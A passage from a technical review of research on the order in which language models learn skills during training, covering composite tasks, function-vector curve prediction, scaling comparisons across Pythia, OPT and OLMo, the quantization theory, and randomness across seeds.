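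A fairer test would apply the relative threshold only to tasks on which both models eventually reach 80%. This would remove the tasks that neither model can do, along with most of the lucky answers. Other researchers may be able to run this test, because the study's project page on Hugging Face, *elemental tasks*, lists a dataset of the models' learning trajectories. The study came out in April 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a critical reply yet.

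### Composite tasks and their components

If the hypothesis is right, a composite task should not emerge before its components, which Liu and colleagues call its parents. The parents of "translate into French and put in capitals" are translating into French and putting text in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either parent. In 19 cases it emerged before one parent, which they call a weak inversion, and in 3 cases it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion.

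If a composite and its two parents emerged in random order, without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, much less than the observed 71%. However, it is unclear what the 76 cases are. There are only 38 composites, so 76 looks like the number of pairs of a composite and one parent. But one such pair can't show whether a composite comes before both parents. If the cases are pairs, chance alone would give 50%.

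The twelve composites that require spelling a word backwards inflate the result. Most models never learned them, and a task that a model never learns can't come before its parents. If these composites account for 24 of the 76 cases and all 24 count as successes, the predicted order held in only 30 of the other 52, or 58%. That is well above a third but not far above half, and it counts ties as successes.

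Even a perfect result would partly follow from arithmetic. Suppose a model translates 85% of words correctly and capitalizes 90% of words correctly. If the errors are independent, it gets both steps right about 77% of the time, so it has passed the 80% threshold on both parents but not on the composite. The composite comes later because it offers more chances to make a mistake, whether or not the model learns the parents first and then builds the composite out of them.

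All three strong inversions involve the task of giving the first letter, and differences in the test inputs may explain them. In the simple version, the example input is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t". In the composite that adds lowercase, the input is a single word, "AFGHANISTAN", and the answer is "a". Picking out the first letter may be easier with a single word than with a sentence, which would make the supposed component harder than the composite.

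Other composite tasks allow shortcuts. One asks the model to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result. That is the first letter of the original word, so a model can pass without being able to reverse words. So a task that people would solve in two steps may not take a model two steps, and the model may not learn the easier-looking part first.

### Predicting learning curves from internal representations

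Liu and colleagues tested the third part of the hypothesis using function vectors. When a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, its internal activity contains a pattern that represents the task. Researchers can summarize this pattern as a list of numbers called a function vector. Earlier research found that adding such a vector to a model's activity can make it do the task without any examples.

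Liu and colleagues asked whether tasks with similar function vectors also have similar learning curves. They did this separately for each of nine models:

1. They calculated a function vector for each task, using only examples that the model answered correctly.
2. They set aside the learning curve of one composite task.
3. They measured how similar that task's vector was to the vectors of the other tasks.
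4. They predicted the missing curve by combining the other tasks' curves, with weights based on these similarities.

The method is called kernel ridge regression. The predicted accuracy at checkpoint t is

ŷ(t) = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t)

where y(t) is the list of the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint, k contains the similarities between the held-out task and each of the others, and K contains the similarities among the others. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

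They repeated this for 26 composites, probably the 38 minus the twelve that require spelling a word backwards. If a model never answers a task correctly, there are no correct examples from which to calculate the task's function vector.

The predictions were fairly good. R², where 1 is a perfect fit, ranged from 0.68 for Crystal and Pythia 410M to 0.84 for OLMo 2 13B. The average error in predicted accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model. For OLMo 2 7B, the prediction for translating from French to English and then capitalizing was almost exact, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 points, but R² was only 0.51 for translating from English to French and then capitalizing.

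When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error across the nine models rose from about 11 points to 24. Much of the earlier accuracy therefore came from using other composite tasks, some of them nearly identical to the one being predicted. For example, a model's curve for "translate from French and capitalize" is easy to predict from its curve for "translate from Spanish and capitalize".

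R² fell much less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69. For OLMo 2 13B it rose from 0.84 to 0.86, while the error more than doubled. An R² calculated from the size of the errors would normally have fallen sharply, so the researchers may have measured the correlation between the predicted and actual curves instead. A predicted curve can have the right shape and still be far too high or too low. With an error of 24 points, a task at 60% could appear to have passed the 80% threshold.

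The method also can't forecast a skill that a model completely lacks, because calculating the function vector requires correct answers. Predicting the held-out task at 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores at 500 billion tokens. The researchers propose using the task suite to monitor training, but these predictions estimate one task's curve from others measured at the same time and don't extend any curve into the future.

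### The order of mathematical skills

Schools teach mathematical skills in a fixed sequence, which gives another way to check the order in which models learn. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses 44 skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum of 41 US states. They range from comparing two numbers up to 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of linear equations in eighth grade.

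For each skill, the researchers wrote rules that generate new problems in symbols, and software calculated the answers. GPT-4 turned the symbols into word problems. To catch mistakes, GPT-4 then translated each word problem back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer changed. They checked 245 problems by hand and found 30 that didn't match the original symbols, 25 of which this procedure had caught. The final set has 4,900 problems, about 110 per skill, so a few lucky answers matter much less than in the shortest tests that Liu and colleagues used.

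The 2024 version of the paper, later revised as *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2025), tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes the same researchers' tests on a subset of OLMo checkpoints. The models tended to learn the skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data were not in that order.

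This agrees with the broad order that Liu and colleagues found using different tasks. But the curriculum goes from easy to hard, so any learner that picks up easy skills first would roughly follow it. Mishra and colleagues also tested finished models, which averaged 91% on first-grade problems, 70% on fourth-grade problems and 38% on eighth-grade problems. Ranking the nine grades in their results table from highest to lowest average score gives an order that correlates with the school order at about 0.88. Difficulty alone could therefore account for most of the match between models and schools.

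The match is not perfect, though. The finished models did better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fifth-grade ones (59%), so a model that learns easy skills first would probably learn many sixth-grade skills before fifth-grade ones.

Families can also have different strengths even when their overall scores are similar. Microsoft's phi-2 scored 63% on the whole set and Meta's CodeLlama 34B scored 64%, but CodeLlama was ahead on fourth-grade problems, 51% to 46%, and phi-2 was ahead on eighth-grade problems, 41% to 30%. These are final scores, so they don't show when either model learned each skill. But a model's overall score doesn't determine which skills it has, and two families could reach a given score on two skills in opposite orders.

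After a model solved a problem, the researchers also asked follow-up questions that changed one of the numbers or added new information. Even strong models sometimes failed these. When a mathematical skill emerges therefore depends on how much variation the test includes, and a model may solve the original problems well before it can handle small changes to them.

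## Does a larger model follow the same sequence, only sooner?

Liu and colleagues compared model families and found that size affected the learning order more than family did, but a rank correlation doesn't show how. A larger model might learn the same skills in the same order but faster, learn the shared skills in a different order, or learn skills that a smaller model never does. More than one of these can be true. The result also depends on whether researchers compare the models at the same number of tokens or at the same perplexity.

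| What size changes | At equal tokens | At equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pace only | The larger model is further along | The models have the same skills |
| Which skills a model ever learns | Some skills never appear in the smaller model | Scores match until the smaller model stops improving, or the smaller model lacks a skill that the larger one has |
| Order | Each model may have a skill that the other lacks | The models differ on at least one skill |

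If perplexity fully determined a model's score on every skill, each skill would appear at a fixed perplexity, and the order would be the same at every size. But the order can also be the same when models with equal perplexity have different scores. For example, a small model might learn plurals at a perplexity of 20 and addition at 12, while a large one learns them at 18 and 10. Both learn plurals first, but their scores differ at equal perplexity. If scores at equal perplexity match only approximately, skills that appear at nearly the same perplexity can appear in a different order at different sizes.

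### The OPT models, up to 175 billion parameters

The main early study is *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022). It uses checkpoints of six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same tokenizer and trained on the same data for 300 billion tokens, so their perplexities are comparable. Each model had between 18 and 36 checkpoints. The first checkpoint came after about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model and 8 billion for the three largest, so the study misses the earliest skills.

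The researchers began with about 102,000 individual tokens from books. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity, usually leaving out the first 10% of training, to see whether it was still falling, had levelled off or was rising. About 40% of the tokens fitted none of these descriptions. Tokens that had levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, mostly punctuation and words like prepositions, had also levelled off in the larger models. Many that had levelled off in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones, as we would expect if the smaller models were simply behind. When the researchers plotted these results against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided.

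The pattern did not hold for a group of tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at during training. Larger models also got worse at these tokens for a while but then recovered. At equal perplexity, the larger models agreed with one another but not with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Part of this is probably a selection effect, because the researchers chose the tokens based on that model's poor results. When they used a different model to choose the tokens, that model's curve stood out instead.

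A second exception is harder to dismiss. Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models consider more likely than large models do. Random tokens and wrong answers didn't work, because larger models gave even these a higher probability. They therefore generated text by scoring each possible next token as

score = P(125M model) − P(30B model)

and discarding the negative scores. The results were mostly grammatical but made little sense. During training, the smallest model found such text more and more likely. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so only at first, and the larger models found it less and less likely. Xia and colleagues conclude that every model goes through a stage of favoring fluent nonsense, and that the smallest never leaves it.

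Models of different sizes also assigned different probabilities to these texts when their perplexity on ordinary text was equal. The two finished models used to generate the texts were bound to differ on them. But those two models also differ in ordinary perplexity, so if ordinary perplexity determined everything, models with equal perplexity would still have assigned the texts the same probability. Size therefore seems to affect more than how fast a model learns.

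Xia and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. Larger models had higher average accuracy after training on the same number of tokens, but smaller models, except the very smallest, did better for the same amount of compute. Models of different sizes had largely similar accuracy when they reached the same perplexity. On six tasks that only the larger models do well by the end of training, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below about 8.

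The researchers' conclusion that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order goes beyond their evidence. They judged the overlap from graphs and did not rank the tasks by when they emerged. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging may hide important differences between tasks.

### Skills that begin at a particular loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with much longer training runs. They trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens,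 largely showed the same relationship between loss and score.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were exams and math word problems in each language, all three large runs stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the exams when they used continuous scores, so strict scoring can't explain it.

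This is good evidence that the eight easier benchmarks start to improve before the four harder ones at every size tested. But the four harder ones all start to improve at about the same loss, so the result doesn't show their order. It also suggests that a smaller model can learn these skills by training longer, if its loss can fall far enough.

The researchers found one exception in LLaMA, another Meta model family, whose results they read from published graphs. Early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suspect that smoothing in the original graphs caused this.

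### Mechanisms that appear at the same number of tokens

Larger models learn some early skills no sooner than smaller ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks. In one, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The others test pronouns, subject-verb agreement and whether the model predicts a later end year for a war that began in 1732.

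In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers also looked for each task's circuit, the small part of the network that performs it. They estimated how much each connection contributed, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activity in the rest of the network with activity from a misleading version of the prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They repeated the search throughout training and checked when four kinds of attention head appeared.

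| Attention head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Favors the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name mover | Copies the correct name | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the probability of words already in the text | In a similar period, at varying speeds |

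The models' performance improved as these heads appeared or just afterwards. Above a certain size, more parameters didn't speed up learning. On the John and Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest were about as slow as the 160-million-parameter model. The larger models' lower learning rates and chance differences between seeds may both have contributed.

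These results suggest that a larger model doesn't speed up every part of the sequence equally. If it learns copying after the same number of tokens as a small model but learns harder skills much sooner, the gap between copying and the harder skills shrinks. Comparing the models at equal perplexity doesn't align these early skills exactly either. If both models form induction heads after 2 billion tokens, and the larger model already has a lower perplexity by then, its induction heads appear at a lower perplexity than the small model's.

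*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also found a sudden improvement in copying at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five sets of Pythia checkpoints it tested. It suggests that training settings the runs share, such as batch size, determine the timing. But the previous Pythia checkpoint is at 1.07 billion tokens, so one model could have learned to copy with about half as many tokens as another. Few other model families can show whether size changes the timing. The original OLMo models have no checkpoint before 4 billion tokens, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* says is probably too late to see induction heads form.

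The circuits are similar but not identical across sizes. On the John and Mary task, the models identify the repeated name, direct attention away from it and copy the other name. The 160-million-parameter model does this without the attention heads that larger models use to spot duplicate tokens. Larger models also tend to use more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

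Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may develop differently.

### When small models get worse

Small models can also get worse late in training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters eventually starts to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues blamed this saturation for the falling benchmark scores in their smaller models. Between its best checkpoint and its last, the 160-million-parameter model fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 46.5% to 43.2% on ARC-Easy.

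The likely cause is the model's last step. A model summarizes the text so far as a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a d of 768, the scores can vary in only 768 independent directions, however well the rest of the model works. Godey and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by giving larger trained models new output layers restricted to fewer directions. Perplexity became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size.

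In the small Pythia models, the directions of the output layer first became almost equally strong, then one suddenly dominated around when performance fell. The explanation fits the 410-million-parameter model less well. Its loss also rose late in training, but its final representations didn't collapse like those of the smaller models.

Saturation can make a small model look as if it never learned a skill. If a score of 75% on SciQ counts as learning the skill, the 160-million-parameter model learns it during training but scores below 75% at its final checkpoint. Researchers who compared only finished models would wrongly conclude that this model was too small to learn the skill.

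Saturation makes perplexity a less reliable way to match models. A saturated model reaches the same perplexity twice, first while improving and again while getting worse, and it may have different skills each time. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a related problem in transformers trained on artificial number sequences. Late in training, their error on new sequences rose while their error on the training sequences kept falling, most clearly in the larger models. Matching models by their error on new sequences would therefore pair different checkpoints than matching them by their training error.

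### Skills that a small model never learns

Some skills do seem to need a minimum size. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the John and Mary task in 300 billion tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a harder case in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The prompts gave labels to items, and the study tracked three abilities:

- copying a label that occurs more than once
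- withholding a label when none is repeated
- choosing the label that belongs to the item's class

At the first checkpoint tested, the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models could both already copy a repeated label. The smaller model learned to withhold a label between 315 and 839 billion tokens, while the larger one mostly did so by 42 billion. Choosing a label by class came last, and the smaller model still couldn't do it after 4 trillion tokens. Its size is a more likely explanation for that failure than a lack of data.

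Neither model shows the full order that the study describes as shared. In the larger model, copying and withholding were both present at the first checkpoint, so we can't tell which came first. In the smaller model, the last skill never appeared. The study also used just one run per model size and only thirty prompts of each type.

A short training run can make a model seem unable to learn a task that it would learn with more training. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0% on a logical deduction task for the first 10,000 steps, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training.

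### When larger models get worse

A larger model isn't always ahead of a smaller one after the same number of training tokens, because some skills decline during training. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) found eight tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse during training even as it improved overall. On five of them, larger models declined more. Those five include two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a common misconception, and Memo Trap, where the task is to write a familiar saying with an unusual ending.

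Better memorization of common phrases could plausibly make Memo Trap harder. If so, a larger model may pass the test early and then fail it, while a smaller model, which has memorized those phrases less well, continues to pass. The decline could also be temporary, like the one on some tokens in the larger OPT models. Michaelov and Bergen can't tell, because Pythia's training stops at 300 billion tokens.

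### Direct comparisons of order

Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by emergence time in models of different sizes. Within OLMo 2, the rankings had a correlation of 0.93 between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, 0.80 between 1 and 7 billion, and 0.72 between 1 and 13 billion. Tasks that the smallest model never learned can't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.72. If that model failed half the tasks, while the largest learned them all at different times and the orders otherwise matched, the correlation would still be about 0.94. The rest of the difference must come from tasks that the two models learned in a different order, whether because of size, chance or errors in the emergence times.

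*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* found closer agreement between Pythia sizes, but on a different measure. It ranked seven benchmarks by how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use on each. The ranking was identical at 160 and 410 million parameters, and only two adjacent benchmarks traded places at 2.8 billion (a correlation of 0.964). However, this ranking doesn't show when the models learned each task.

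No published study seems to have ranked skills by emergence time across the sizes of one model family beyond 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues studied models of up to 175 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues studied LLaMA models of up to 65 billion, but both compared scores at equal perplexity or loss. The public checkpoints of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model would allow a direct test at a somewhat larger size.

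## What fixes the order, and what leaves it to chance?

Models of different sizes, families and seeds agree on much of the order, so its main causes are probably things the models share. Frequency in the training text accounted for much of the order in which models learn single tokens, and skills that help with many tokens may come early for the same reason. But some skills appear at very different times when only the seed changes, so shared causes don't fully determine when a skill is learned.

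### The most useful skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that what a model learns consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule or a small algorithm, and a model either has it or lacks it. If a quantum helps with a share p of all tokens and cuts the loss on each of them from b to a, learning it lowers the average loss by

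p × (b − a)

A well-trained model should learn the quanta in descending order of this quantity, a ranking called the Q Sequence. If b − a is about the same for every quantum, frequency alone determines the order.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a model has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss comes from the ones it hasn't learned and is roughly proportional to n^−α. The loss therefore follows a smooth curve as n grows, even though the model learns each quantum in a single jump.

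Under the theory, every model would learn the same skills in the same order, and a larger model or a longer run would only get further through that order. This is stronger than a high rank correlation between models, which allows some differences in order.

To test this, the researchers trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones, and the networks weren't told which three. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned individual tasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers expected learning time to be proportional to 1/p, where p is the task's frequency, but it was closer to p^−0.81. A task ten times rarer than another took about 6.5 times as long to learn, and one only 10% rarer would take about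 9% longer.

The training algorithm also affects how far apart in training two skills are learned. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each update, to train a network on two such tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. They suggest that the common task dominates the updates until the network has learned it, and then the rare task makes rapid progress. In a simplified model of the process, the rare task's learning time grew roughly in proportion to 1/p with plain gradient descent and more slowly with Adam, but the tasks were learned in the same order with both.

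Network size seems to work in a similar way. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), narrow networks learned only the most frequent tasks, and wider ones added rarer ones. But when frequency fell steeply from common tasks to rare ones, the wider networks used some of their extra capacity to learn the common tasks more thoroughly.

The theory is much harder to test on language, because nobody has a list of the quanta. Michaud and colleagues tried to find some in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens that it predicted well. They put two tokens in the same group if similar changes to the model's weights would improve both predictions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24. The theory implied about −1.08, which is within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. Since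 they examined only one finished model, their result doesn't show the order in which it learned to predict the groups. Liu and colleagues add that quanta found in this way often don't correspond to skills that a person would recognize.

The units may not be discrete either. As the Pythia models get larger, the loss on most tokens improves at several sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to most tokens, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar units from assumptions about the data and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. This fits the results of Evanson and colleagues, who found that performance on nearly all their grammar probes improved from the start. Even then, frequency could set the order by determining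 how fast each skill improves.

### Skills that build on other skills

Michaud and colleagues treat the quanta as independent, and they acknowledge that a network of dependencies may be more realistic. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add this to the theory. They estimate the time needed to learn a skill as

T ∝ κ / p

where κ is the skill's conditional complexity, or how hard it is to learn given what the model can already do. Their example is a network that has to compute x⁸. Doing this directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. Learning to square lowers κ for x⁸, so squaring tends to come first even if both are equally common.

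They tested this on pairs of artificial tasks. The parent task is to determine whether two particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The child task combines that answer with the answer for two other bits. The network is trained only on final answers, so it can also learn a child task without learning its parent. The table pools the results of three seeds.

| How common the child is, relative to its parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
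|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A parent therefore helps a model learn its child sooner but isn't necessary, and a child that is common enough is usually learned before its parent. The same could be true of some of the composite tasks that emerged before their components in Liu and colleagues' study. How much a parent helps also depends on the setup. In a deeper hierarchy, each extra level added only about 14% to the learning time after Minniti and colleagues adjusted for frequency. At that rate, a child twice as common as its parent should be learned first, but in the two-level experiment this happened in only 7 of 96 pairs.

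Even without dependencies, frequency didn't completely determine the order. When the researchers used 64 tasks of the same type that differed in frequency, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, −0.77 and −0.71 across three seeds. The correlation is negative because common tasks take less time to learn. If the departures from frequency order were unrelated between seeds, the learning orders of two seeds would correlate at about 0.57, the product of two such correlations. The real agreement is probably higher, because some tasks share bits, which could shift them in the same direction in every run.

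All of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Minniti and colleagues also studied a small transformer that learned to write numbers as words, but they have not tested the theory on ordinary text.

### Two equally common skills

Suppose that two skills, X and Y, are equally common and equally hard, and neither helps with the other. A simple model from *Physics of Skill Learning* shows what happens. Let u be the share of a skill that the network still lacks, which falls from 1 to 0 during training. For skill i,

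du_i/dt = −η × p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

Here η is a learning rate and N₀ stands for the part of each update that helps no skill. The rest of the update is divided among the skills, and a skill that is common and mostly unlearned gets the largest share.

The denominator is the same for both skills, so if p is also the same, the ratio of u_X to u_Y never changes. If both start at 1, the network reaches 80% on both at the same moment. If the initial weights put X at 0.99 and Y at 1, X stays ahead and passes every threshold first, but another seed could give Y the advantage. Since nothing else separates the skills, each should come first in about half of all runs.

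We can also calculate how large a difference in frequency it takes to overcome a head start. The solution of the equation is

u_i(t) = u_i(0) × C(t)^p_i

where C falls from 1 toward 0 and is the same for all skills. Suppose that X starts at 1, Y starts at 0.9, and a skill counts as learned when u reaches 0.2. X then comes first only if it is more than ln(5)/ln(4.5) = 1.07 times as common as Y. If X is 5% more common, Y still wins in this run. If X is twice as common, Y wins only if it starts at less than 0.45, with more than half of the skill already in place.

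In a real network, the head start would stand for everything that the seed changes, including events later in training. The same amount of luck can decide which of two skills is learned first when they are nearly equally common, but not when one is far more common than the other.

### The same ability at scattered steps

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that chance matters in language models. It used the PolyPythias runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, to find when particular abilities emerged.

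| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying a string | Give the last token when a string appears a second time |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing the two together earlier |
| Pattern completion | Give the next entry in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Complete the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary" |

Each test was a single prompt. A model counted as having the ability if the correct token was its most likely next token at the final checkpoint. The emergence time was the first checkpoint where this was true, which the researchers found by binary search.

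Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned to copy the string at steps scattered across training. All ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at smaller sizes. Larger models learned earlier on average in all four tests. Even small models learned in-context repetition fairly early, but most seeds often still couldn't identify the indirect object at around the size of the smallest GPT-2.

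The scoring rule can't have produced these jumps. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, which stayed very low until it rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints.

Pattern completion is an especially useful test of the Q Sequence because Michaud and colleagues identified continuing a numbered sequence as one of the quanta in Pythia. The skill appears abruptly, as their theory predicts, but not at the same time in every seed, even though the frequency of numbered lists in the training data is the same for all seeds.

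Differences in exposure are unlikely to explain why one seed learns a skill and another never does. If a skill helps with one token in a million, a Pythia run would include about two such tokens per step and about 2,100 in its first 1,000 steps. If these tokens were spread at random, their counts would typically differ by about 3% between two seeds. The difference would be larger if the tokens were bunched in a few documents, but hardly large enough to explain why only one seed learns the skill.

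Scattered emergence times alone don't prove that the order varies, because some seeds could learn everything more slowly. However, van der Wal and colleagues found that nearly all seeds of the same size had similar benchmark accuracy throughout training, so seeds don't seem to differ much in overall learning speed. If so, an ability that appears early in one seed and late in another must change its order relative to some of the skills that all seeds learn at about the same time. Baherwani and colleagues don't report how often any two of their four abilities swapped order.

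### Why an ability can be late or missing

Their explanation involves the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens. To copy a string, the model needs one head that looks at the previous token and another that uses this information to find what followed the current token when it first appeared. Either head alone brings little benefit. In models that had just learned the task, both kinds of head had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right tokens.

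To check whether these patterns cause the ability, the researchers copied them into an earlier version of the model:

1. They took the first checkpoint that had the ability and the checkpoint just before it.
2. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the attention weights of every head in the later one.
3. They replaced the weights of one head in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one, changed nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for every head.
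4. They selected up to 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their weights together.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing more heads recovered more of it. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the right attention patterns but had not learned to produce them.

The result is less surprising than it appears, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on this prompt, and an attention pattern that points to "Mary" already supplies much of the answer. The test shows that better attention is enough to bring out the ability. Copying some other part of the later checkpoint might work as well, and the test can't show why the patterns form much earlier with one seed than with another.

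Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task, which they call a linear map. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. There are 560 possible sets of three, and a head that attends to two of the right bits does no better than one that attends to none, because two of the bits give no information about the answer without the third.

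The average loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times. All 16 bits come up equally often and depend on the same number of inputs, so this experiment in a real transformer closely matches the example of two equally common skills. The researchers give no figures for how much the orders differed. They also describe drawing the rules separately for each training run, so the seeds may not all have had the same 16 bits to learn.

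When they nudged the attention toward the right input bits, the model learned the task almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits out of 16, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. Models with more attention heads also learned faster. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger Pythia models acquire these abilities earlier and more reliably.

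A change in training can also affect when one ability emerges without affecting another. When Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data before the usual text, in-context repetition tended to emerge earlier, but pattern completion did not consistently do so. This result is tentative because they used only four seeds.

The experiments on Pythia covered only elementary abilities, in models with at most 410 million parameters. The researchers say it is an open question whether the findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

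Some of the scatter probably also comes from testing each task with a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times within one run. All ten of the largest models solved the original copying prompt, but only seven solved every prompt when the researchers tried several. However, the heads behind different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. Averaging over hundreds of prompts might show more gradual improvement, at more similar times across seeds.

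"Never" here means that the model failed at the last checkpoint, so a run that learned an ability and then lost it would count as never having had it. The researchers report that models kept an ability once they had it, but two of the 410-million-parameter runs got much worse on benchmarks late in training.

### Runs that fall into two clusters

Ten seeds are too few to show the full range of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of several sizes, using 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, with relatively few runs in between.

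This gives another explanation for sudden jumps as models get larger. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some test, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over six model sizes.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 14% | 26% | 39% | 56% | 69% | 82% |
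| Most common type of score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises gradually, and four in ten models of size 3 have the skill. But a developer who trains one model per size will most likely see 5% at size 3 and 90% at size 4, and may wrongly conclude that the skill requires size 4. In just over half of such series, a larger model would lack the skill that a smaller one had.

The same applies to training steps. If seeds acquire a skill at different times, the share of seeds that have it rises gradually, even though each run acquires it abruptly.

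Zhao and colleagues found this pattern. The most common accuracy on addition jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where success suddenly became possible. There does seem to be a minimum size for success, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

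Making the network larger didn't always help, either. In counting, widening it lowered the chance of success over part of the range of widths before raising it again.

The runs still formed clusters when the researchers used a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token. They checked this because the original scoring, which counted an answer only if every digit was right, might have produced the clusters.

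### Larger models with a new final layer

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with trained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

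| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more in all runs |

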